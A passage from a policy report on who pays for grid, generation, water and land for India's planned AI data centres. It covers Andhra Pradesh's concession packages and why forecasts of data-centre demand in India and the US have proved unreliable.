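If local works for 15 GW cost the same per gigawatt as in the example, and data centres again kept only 40% of the capacity, the unused part would cost ₹13.5 billion a year, about as much as the subsidy advance the state approved in July.

CERC already protects other users against solar and wind developers that pull out. A developer whose plant needs new lines has to provide a bank guarantee equal to the capital cost of those lines. If it gives up its connection after construction contracts have been awarded, the money goes towards reducing everyone else's transmission charges. Requiring every large campus to guarantee the full cost of its lines in the same way would remove most of the risk in the example.

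#### Unused power stations cost more

The utility may also have signed a long contract for 1 GW of generation to serve the campus. A rough assumption is that keeping a new coal plant available costs ₹20 million per megawatt a year. The 600 MW that the campus does not need would then cost ₹12 billion a year, thirteen times as much as the unused wires. The utility could sell some of that power in the evening, when prices are high. But if data centre demand fell short across the country, evening prices would probably be lower too.

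### What Andhra Pradesh has offered

Andhra Pradesh publishes unusually detailed orders for individual projects. The table shows the most the state will give up or pay for three projects, in billions of rupees. The figures for Reliance's campus in Vizianagaram district come from Deccan Herald's *Andhra Pradesh offers Rs 19K cr incentives to Reliance*, and those for the other two come from The New Indian Express's *Two major data centres get land and incentives in Andhra Pradesh*.

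| Concession | Reliance | ReNew, 1,000 MW | Data Centre Holdings, 486 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹1 off each kilowatt-hour for 15 years | 31.1 | 25 | Limit not stated |
| No state transmission charges for 20 years | 50 | 30 | Not stated |
| No electricity duty for 15 or 20 years | 1.9 | 2 | Limit not stated |
| Subsidy for machinery and equipment | 45 | 37 | 18 |
| Refunds of state sales tax | 43.3 | 50 | Limits not stated |
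| Refund of spending on grid works | None | Not stated | 1.5 |

Reliance's electricity concessions add up to ₹83 billion. During the first 15 years, when all three apply, they average about ₹4.7 billion a year. Cheaper water, discounted fibre access and a waiver of right-of-way fees bring the package to ₹191 billion, or 18% of the planned investment. The package also includes a 25% discount on land and exemption from stamp duty, which have no stated value.

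This is an upper estimate of the revenue forgone. It assumes that every limit is fully used and that Reliance would have built the same campus in Andhra Pradesh without any help. If the company would otherwise have gone to another state, Andhra Pradesh would never have collected most of that revenue. The equipment subsidy is different because the state has to pay it out.

The limits also suggest how much electricity the state expects these campuses to buy. Reliance's discount of ₹1 per kilowatt-hour runs out after 31.1 TWh, an average draw of only 237 MW over 15 years. The limit on Reliance's electricity duty is exactly what a duty of ₹0.06 per kilowatt-hour would raise on 31.1 TWh, so officials probably used the same consumption forecast for both limits.

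ReNew's limits follow the same pattern and imply an average of 190 MW for a 1,000 MW campus. The state expects these sites either to fill slowly or to get most of their power elsewhere, such as from their own solar farms. If a campus drew 1 GW at a 70% load factor and bought it all at the discounted rate, it would use up Reliance's discount in about five years.

Other states rely more on general rules. Maharashtra and Karnataka, for example, offer data centres industrial rates that are open to many operators. Gujarat combines relief from electricity duty with tariff subsidies and access to renewable power, according to S&P Global. The total cost of such concessions is harder to work out because it depends on how many data centres open.

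### A distribution licence for a data centre

The licence that Andhra Pradesh has decided to give Google's data centre could be worth more than any of these discounts. An April 2026 order lets a developer with at least 300 MW of connected load in the state count as a distribution company for its own sites. It can then buy power from any lawful source without paying the cross-subsidy surcharge or the additional surcharge.

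A 1 GW campus using 6.1 TWh a year would save about ₹9.2 billion annually without a cross-subsidy surcharge, assumed here to be ₹1.50 per kilowatt-hour. The Financial Express column argues that Google would have been a "gold mine" for the local utility as an ordinary customer, and that the state should have found another way to give it cheaper power.

In return, the utility does not have to buy generation or build a network for the campus, so it would not bear the ₹12 billion a year in the earlier example. The licence holder pays for its connection and must get at least 51% of its electricity from renewable sources. Existing customers cannot switch to the scheme, which protects the utility's current income. It is reasonable for a utility with weak finances to give up a possible profit to avoid a large risk, but the state could have kept some of that profit by setting a reduced surcharge.

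The order also requires licence holders to pay transmission charges. Andhra Pradesh has undercut that principle by waiving its own transmission charges for Reliance and ReNew, up to the limits in the table.

The licence may not survive a legal challenge. The Supreme Court ruled against Indian Railways because it used the electricity itself and did not supply other consumers, and a data centre does much the same. Kacker and Jain say in *A power verdict with consequences beyond Railways* that the ruling makes it considerably harder for data centres to rely on this status. Data centres may need a regular licence, like the one Uttar Pradesh's regulator granted a data centre developer in 2023, and would have to show that they intend to supply other consumers. Indian Railways now faces backdated surcharge bills, and a data centre that lost its licence could face them too.

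### The argument over who should pay

Prasada, the junior IT minister, said on 14 October that data centres in some countries were taking power from consumers, who then paid more. "So we don't want to get into that," he said, according to The Tribune. The same day, Andreas Schierenbeck of Hitachi Energy told CNA that consumers and taxpayers would ultimately pay for grid upgrades. He argued that not upgrading would cost more in the long run, and that stronger grids could eventually lower energy costs by letting more power stations connect.

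Data centres are consumers too, so both men could be right if regulators charged data centres for all the costs they cause. India's present rules do this fairly well for a dedicated line, less well for shared capacity that a customer gives up, and hardly at all where a state waives the charges.

The case for concessions is that power is often a data centre operator's largest operating expense, as Varma and Pathak note in *India wants more data centres*. A discount can therefore decide which state wins an ordinary data centre.

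The argument is much weaker for AI. A discount of ₹1 per kilowatt-hour saves a campus drawing 1 GW about $10,500 an hour, while its computers lose roughly $1.1 million in value an hour. An AI company should care far more about getting power a few months earlier than about a saving equal to about 1% of that loss. Andhra Pradesh could probably offer less money and a firmer connection date without losing many AI projects.

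Girishkumar Kadam of the credit-rating agency ICRA told Sharma that utilities are already losing business customers to renewable power bought through open access. Utilities are responding by discounting electricity used in solar hours. The discounts have limited appeal for data centres, which need just as much power at night.

### What the national policy says so far

India still had no dedicated national policy for data centres in mid-October. Prasada announced that one was coming but did not say what it would contain or when it would appear, according to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy* (2026). His remark about consumers is therefore a statement of intent, and there is no rule yet on how to share the costs.

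An earlier draft focused on attracting investment. According to Aryan (2025), in *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years*, it proposed tax exemptions of up to 20 years for developers that met targets for capacity, energy efficiency and jobs. It also asked the IT ministry to work with the power ministry and grid planners on access to electricity. The reported provisions do not cover who should pay for grid upgrades. According to EdexLive's *NITI Aayog framework demands domestic R&D and varsity tie-ups*, the central government has since introduced a tax holiday until 2047 for eligible foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres.

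The power ministry is working on a separate roadmap. In July it began consulting developers and transmission and distribution companies about reliable supply, green power and grid stability, according to Deccan Chronicle's *What India Can Learn from the US About Data Centres* (2026). State regulators will still set most tariffs, whatever the two ministries decide.

### NITI Aayog's framework

NITI Aayog made the most specific official proposals on costs in a framework for assessing data centres, published on the day Prasada spoke. According to The Indian Express' *Why NITI Aayog wants stricter power, water checks before approving data centres*, it recommends that developers pay for infrastructure built only for them, and that everyone who benefits from a shared upgrade contribute to its cost. It also recommends that states approve additional load only after the equipment to supply it is working.

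Under the framework, states should also weigh a project's benefits against all the public support it receives, and pay incentives only as the developer meets measurable targets. For example, the stated limits on concessions for ReNew's project total about ₹144 billion, and the company expects to create 1,880 jobs. That is up to ₹77 million, or about $800,000, per job. Jobs are not the only benefit, but the others would have to be large to justify that cost.

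States can ignore the advice. The Tribune's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* reports that the framework is meant to support decisions without adding a layer of regulation. States competing for the same campus have little reason to be the first to apply it strictly.

#### Water

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. One AI data centre can use up to 2 million litres a day, according to an estimate cited in Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water*. If that refers to a site like the 100 MW example, the site uses about 1.2 litres for each kilowatt-hour used by its computers. At that rate, 50 GW of data centres would need around 260 billion litres a year, or 0.7 billion litres a day, compared with Mumbai's public water supply of roughly 4 billion litres a day.

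Existing sites seem to use much less. Nxtra reported consuming 216 million litres in 2025, and STT GDC India withdrew 1,149 million litres in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst*. That averages about 40,000 litres a day for each of Nxtra's 15 large sites and 105,000 for each of STT's 30 sites. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a site may return some of the water it withdraws to the source. AdaniConneX does not publish a separate figure.

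The Secretariat's *Cloud Ambitions, Ground Realities* points out that air cooling saves water but uses more electricity. If it raised the average PUE from 1.4 to 1.5, data centres with 50 GW of demand would use another 22 TWh a year, about twice what all Indian data centres use today. Amazon says its planned 422 MW site near Mumbai will not consume water for cooling, so residents' worries about its electricity use may be better founded than their worries about water.

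Local water supply in a dry summer matters more than the national total. NITI Aayog wants states to compare water supply and demand in each river catchment, season by season, over 20 to 30 years, and to protect the water that households and farmers already rely on. Where fresh water is too scarce, it says data centres should use desalinated water if feasible, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability*. Desalination takes about 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per thousand litres, so it would add less than 1% to a data centre's electricity consumption.

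#### Land

ReNew's 1,000 MW campus will take up 433 acres. At that density, 50 GW of data centres would need about 21,700 acres (88 square kilometres). The solar farms would need far more land. At a typical four acres per megawatt, the 3 GW of solar in CleanMax's design for a single 1 GW data centre would cover 12,000 acres, nearly 28 times the area of ReNew's campus.

The framework recommends that states prepare zones for data centres in advance, checking land titles, water and grid capacity. It also recommends that they restrict building where floods, cyclones or water shortages make it too risky. Raj (2026), in *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres*, reports that the framework favours areas rich in renewable energy where building there avoids long-distance transmission. Such zones would also give grid planners a list of likely sites, which they now lack.

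## How far can such forecasts be trusted?

India's planners have a poor record of forecasting this far ahead. Their estimate of peak demand in 2021-22, made about a decade earlier, was 40% too high. Some forecasts for Indian data centres have been too high and others too low. The most accurate ones predicted that capacity would double in two or three years, whereas the October forecast covers nine years and implies 25-fold growth from the present 2 GW.

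### India's Electric Power Surveys

The Central Electricity Authority (CEA) forecasts national electricity demand in a series of Electric Power Surveys. The 18th survey forecast a peak of 283.5 GW in 2021-22, as India's Ministry of Power told Parliament. The 19th, published in January 2017, lowered that to 225.8 GW. The actual peak was 203 GW, according to the CEA's *Report on Twentieth Electric Power Survey of India* (2022).

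The table also compares the forecasts for 2026-27 with May's record of 270.8 GW. Demand could still exceed that record before the year ends in March.

| Survey | Forecast for 2021-22, GW | Error | Forecast for 2026-27, GW | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18th | 283.5 | +40% | 400.7 | +48% |
| 19th | 225.8 | +11% | 298.8 | +10% |
| 20th | – | – | 277.2 | +2% |

The CEA blames the 19th survey's error on slow economic growth, the pandemic and heavy rain in 2019-20. But the pandemic explains only part of the error, because the survey's forecast was already 9% too high for 2019-20, which ended just as India's first lockdown began. The 18th survey's forecast was 25% too high by 2016-17. For the years after that, the survey forecast that peak demand would grow by 7% a year, but it grew by 5%.

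The 20th survey has done much better, but it looked only four years ahead and started from a corrected base.

If the October forecast were as far off as the 18th survey, data centres would need 36 GW instead of 50 GW. The error could easily be larger, because the CEA's method relies on differences among millions of homes, pumps and factories cancelling out, while only a few companies will decide how many AI campuses India gets.

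### Forecasts for Indian data centres

The property consultancy JLL underestimated the industry's early growth. Its *India’s Data Centre Industry to See Threefold Revenue Growth in Five Years* expected companies to add 431 MW between 2020 and 2024 to an existing 350 MW. In 2020, its *India’s data centre industry capacity to triple by 2025 to 1078 MW* made a higher forecast, but this was still too low. Its *Data centre in India 2022 year end update and three year outlook* came closer by counting capacity that customers had already committed to take.

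Two credit-rating agencies overestimated growth in 2022. CRISIL expected capacity to double in under three years, according to Business Standard's *Data centre capacity to double by FY25 with Rs 40,000 cr investment*. In *Data Centres* (2022), ICRA said companies were likely to add about 4,000 MW in five years to the existing 1,000 MW or so. Almost three years later, companies had added only about 250 MW, by ICRA's count. In *Data Centres (DC)* (2025), ICRA put the pipeline at 3,000 to 3,500 MW, to be delivered over seven to ten years.

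Three other forecasts were fairly accurate. Laothamatas's *India Data Centre Market to Double Capacity by 2025* (2022) reports one by Colliers, and IndBiz's *India's data centre market to attract US$ 5 bn by 2025* (2023) reports one by the investment bank Avendus. CRISIL made the third in *Data centres to log Rs 45,000 crore investments in three fiscals* (2023).

| Forecaster and date | Target date | Forecast, MW | Outcome, MW | Error |
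|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL, about 2019 | End of 2024 | 781 | 1,030 | −24% |
| JLL, 2020 | 2025 | 1,078 | 1,520 | −29% |
| ICRA, May 2022 | Mid-2027 | about 5,000 | about 2,000 (expected) | +150% |
| CRISIL, June 2022 | March 2025 | 1,700–1,800 | 1,250 | +36 to +44% |
| Colliers, December 2022 | 2025 | up to 1,500 | 1,520 | −1% |
| JLL, end of 2022 | 2025 | 1,400 | 1,520 | −8% |
| Avendus, May 2023 | 2025 | 1,700 | 1,520 | +12% |
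| CRISIL, November 2023 | March 2026 | 1,700 | about 1,560 | +9% |

The outcome for 2025 is Savills' count, and using a different count would change how accurate the forecasts look. Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Surpasses 1.6 GW in 2025* gives a higher total from the consultancy Knight Frank, and Realty & More's *India's Data Centre Capacity Set to Zoom in 2026* (2026) gives about 1,700 MW from CBRE. On CBRE's figure, Avendus was exactly right and JLL's 2020 forecast was 37% too low. ICRA's latest forecast implies the 2,000 MW figure for mid-2027.

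Forecasts for two or three years ahead do well partly because many of the buildings are already under construction. Even so, Data Centre Magazine (2025) still printed a forecast of 2,070 MW for the end of that year in its December issue, 36% above Savills' count. CBRE expected 500 MW of new capacity in 2026, but companies opened only 85 MW in the first half of the year, according to JLL figures in SSMB's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 6 GW by 2029* (2026).

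### How many American requests turn into data centres?

American developers may apply to several utilities for the same campus, so one project can appear in several forecasts. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* calls many of the requests in Texas "phantom" loads of this kind.

The clearest evidence comes from Ohio, where the largest utility, AEP Ohio, began charging developers for engineering studies. In mid-2025 it had 50 customers wanting a total of 30 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. Once developers had to pay for the studies, they requested them for only 13 GW. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that by February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, or 19% of the original total.

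AEP Ohio says the missing projects were speculative, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), but some may have been real projects that went elsewhere. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a think tank that opposes the new terms, argues that they risk driving data centres to other states. Developers have yet to build much of the 5.6 GW, so an even smaller share of requests could become working data centres.

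The numbers in Texas are larger and less settled. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had applications for 321 GW with no studies submitted, and had observed only 5.9 GW of large new loads running (ERCOT, 2026). By late July the requests totalled 498 GW. About 205 GW of that had the studies and technical models needed for ERCOT's first joint assessment of large loads, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026). Even that is more than twice the state's record peak demand.

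#### Data centres that use less than they book

Data centres that do open may use far less power than they reserved. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues obtained meter readings from 54 sites in Texas and followed those with at least four and a half years of operation. On average, a site's highest draw levelled off after two years at 40 to 50% of its approved connection. Its typical daily peak was about 20% of the connection for the first 1,000 days and later rose to 30%.

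Researchers checked a sample of planned projects against permits, satellite images and interviews with developers. Their estimates of Texas capacity in 2027 still ranged from 19 to 40 GW, depending mainly on how late the projects would run. If the range is that wide for two years ahead, a single number for 2035 deserves little confidence.

### What carries over to India

Developers in India have an incentive to apply in several places, because states compete for the same campuses and reserving inter-state grid capacity costs only about $1 million per gigawatt. If the power ministry's 26.3 GW shrank by the same proportion as the requests in Ohio, about 11 GW would reach the study stage and 5 GW would end in signed contracts.

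But Ohio's percentages may not apply to India, where some of the proposed projects may already have land, customers or signed agreements. Indian developers have also carried out their near-term plans fairly well. In September 2022 they planned to open 1,015 MW by the end of 2025 (Shinde, *Over 45 new data centres to come up in India by 2025*). JLL's figures imply that the industry added about 880 MW in that time, though not necessarily at the same sites.

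The low use of connections in Texas is also only a rough guide for India. The sample includes 13 cryptocurrency mines, which commonly shut down when power is expensive, and only six AI data centres. India's data centres draw about 68% of their IT capacity on average, according to official figures, and 2.8% of their space is vacant.

If "50 GW" means contracted load and Indian sites peaked at the same share of it as sites in Texas, their individual peaks would add up to 20 to 25 GW. If they peaked at the same share as the example site earlier in this report, the total would be 42 GW.

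### Why forecasts come out too high

Counting proposals as demand has caused the largest errors. The list of 22 projects that the Ministry of Power gave Parliament in February 2025 will probably lead to another. It includes 13 projects in Chennai that need 2,565 MW by March 2028. At the end of 2025, Chennai's data centres had a total of 243 MW of IT capacity. Even if the 2,565 MW is contracted load and represents only 1,710 MW of IT capacity, the city's total would have to grow eightfold in 27 months.

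Forecasters can overestimate demand by assuming that every proposed project will open and that each will draw all the power it has booked. If only half of the projects open and each draws half of what it booked, demand will be a quarter of the forecast.

The effect of forecasters' financial interests is harder to detect in the results. Property consultancies earn fees when developers build, and GE Vernova earns money when utilities buy equipment. Yet early forecasts by JLL, a property consultancy, were too low, and the two largest overestimates came from rating agencies. Eight forecasts are too few to rule out bias, and JLL has since become much more optimistic. In June 2025 it expected 1.8 GW by the end of 2027, according to W.Media's *India's DC Industry capacity expected to touch 1.8 GW by 2027* (2025). By September 2026 it expected 6 GW by 2029.

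Utilities also benefit from high forecasts, because regulators usually let them earn a return on what they build. Ohio's manufacturers accuse AEP Ohio of overstating data centre demand by at least 3.3 GW even after it halved its forecast, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. But the manufacturers help pay for the grid, so they benefit from a low forecast.

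### Why forecasts come out too low

Planners who rely on past trends can miss a new kind of customer. The CEA's 20th survey is dated November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. It projected each customer group's demand from its past growth, giving more weight to recent years, and then adjusted for new developments. Its summary lists electric vehicles, green hydrogen and rooftop solar among those developments, but not data centres.

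The official estimate of data-centre demand in 2031-32 nearly doubled between March and July 2026. If developers build all the proposed projects, the March estimate will have been about half of actual demand. But the increase may only reflect a rush of announcements.

The capacity that companies have built is better evidence that forecasts can be too low. In 2024 JLL expected India to have 1,521 MW by the end of 2026, according to Tech Observer's *India’s data centre capacity to surge 66% by 2026*, and India passed that total at least six months early.

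Assumptions about who will build the data centres have also changed quickly. In September 2025, Kang and Chauhan expected leased buildings to provide more than 95% of new capacity over five years. A year later, JLL expected hyperscalers to build nearly 30% of it themselves, according to IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). A forecast based on the leasing market would miss most of this self-built capacity.

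Counting only signed contracts can also make a forecast too low. In a congested area, a customer may be unable to sign until the utility has capacity to offer, while the utility will not plan new capacity until the customer signs. AEP, AEP Ohio's parent company, called this a "circular reference" and argued for including some unsigned customers. It included unsigned customers only if they controlled their land and were ready to sign, and it reduced the capacity they requested to the minimum share they would have to pay for, 60% in Ohio.

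### Will cheaper computing reduce demand?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year. Even so, electricity use by the world's data centres rose from about 415 TWh in 2024, according to IEA figures in Financial Express, to 485 TWh in 2025.

Electricity use depends on the number of tasks and the energy each one takes. Suppose the energy per task falls tenfold a year. This is somewhat slower than the fall in cost per task, part of which comes from cheaper chips. If the number of tasks grows 12-fold a year, electricity use rises by 20% a year and doubles in four years. If it grows ninefold, electricity use falls by 10% a year and is a third lower after four years. Nobody can forecast the number of tasks four years ahead accurately enough to tell which of these will happen.

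Cheaper computing raises electricity demand only if use grows faster than efficiency. That can happen if lower prices lead people to use AI for work they would not have paid for before, or if people keep switching to models that do more computing per task. Cheaper computing lowers demand only if people run out of valuable new uses or are content with today's quality at a lower price.

Efficiency gains may do little to reduce electricity use in the short run. An AI chip draws roughly the same power whichever model it runs, so while customers keep the chips busy, electricity use depends on the number of chips installed. Efficiency gains reduce it only when companies have enough computing and stop buying more. Kang and Chauhan acknowledge that efficiency is uncertain, but their low scenario assumes infrastructure problems and their high scenario assumes faster expansion by hyperscalers. Neither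 scenario assumes that computing will need less power than expected.

#### Computing for users abroad

A forecaster could be right about the world's demand for computing and still be wrong about India, because some of that computing can be done in other countries. An Indian bank may have to keep its data in India, but Meta can train a model wherever it finds power and chips.

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 465 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. Each percentage point of that growth equals about 0.8 GW of data centre capacity, at the 70% load factor used earlier. If India's share were five points lower than expected, the country would need almost 4 GW less, a reduction of about twice its present capacity. Tax rules, electricity prices or a war could change the share by that much.

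### What each mistake would cost

If India prepares for 20 GW of data centres in 2030 and only 8 GW are built, bulk transmission for the other 12 GW would have cost $4 billion to $7 billion, based on the earlier estimates. Keeping 12 GW of new coal plants available would cost another $2.5 billion a year.

However, India's peak demand has grown by almost 14 GW a year since 2021-22, so other customers could need the spare power stations within about a year. A similar surplus would last much longer in a country with flat demand. It would also last longer at a substation beside an empty campus, which may have no other customers nearby. In Ohio, other customers would pay for unneeded transmission if the data centres did not materialise, according to an AEP Ohio executive quoted by Utility Dive.

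India might prepare for 8 GW of data centres when developers want 20 GW. If utilities connected them all, the extra 12 GW would draw an average of 8.4 GW through the night, more than September's worst shortage. If utilities refused, finished buildings would stand idle. At HyperVault's building cost and Adani's interest rate, a year's interest on a 1 GW campus financed entirely by debt would be about $555 million, comparable to the $300 million to $600 million cost of bulk transmission for the campus.

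Building somewhat too much of the shared national network is therefore a less costly mistake than building too little. Prasad, the CEA's chairperson, told ANI that the country should never run short of capacity, The Tribune reported. There is less reason to overbuild equipment that only one campus can use.

Inflated forecasts can also delay the transmission lines that real customers need. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, made a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the state's record. It then proposed reducing the figure, with one option based on the share of past projects that had connected to the grid (ERCOT, 2026). The regulator let ERCOT skip its 2026 regional transmission plan while the forecast was being settled (ERCOT, 2026).

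### Phased connections and deposits

Ohio's rules make developers of new data centres above 25 MW commit money before the utility builds for them. Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the developer of a 1 GW campus can build up over four years, but must contract for at least 500 MW in the first year, then 650, 800 and 900 MW. The developer must then stay under contract for another eight years.

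Ohio's minimum monthly charge is based on up to 85% of contracted capacity, according to the law firm Vorys. A campus that contracted for 1 GW and never drew more than 400 MW could still pay for 850 MW. In the earlier Indian example, the same campus would pay only 18 months of charges on the capacity it gave up. Ohio also requires collateral from companies without strong credit ratings and ample cash, and charges a fee for leaving early.

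These terms discourage developers from applying in several places or asking for twice what they need. They also reduce the risk of building too little, because a signed contract gives the utility a firm reason to start work on a line. Texas is trying a related approach. According to Vegas, ERCOT will tell each project how many megawatts it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032 and what it must pay.

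If one Indian state adopted strict terms on its own, it could lose projects to its neighbours, as the Buckeye Institute fears for Ohio. The central regulator could avoid this by requiring the same deposit from every large customer on the inter-state network, though states would still control connections to their own networks.

Phasing also suits some equipment better than the rest. A utility can add transformers one at a time as a campus grows. But it needs to secure the land for a power line and choose the size of the towers at the start, before it knows whether the later phases will be built.
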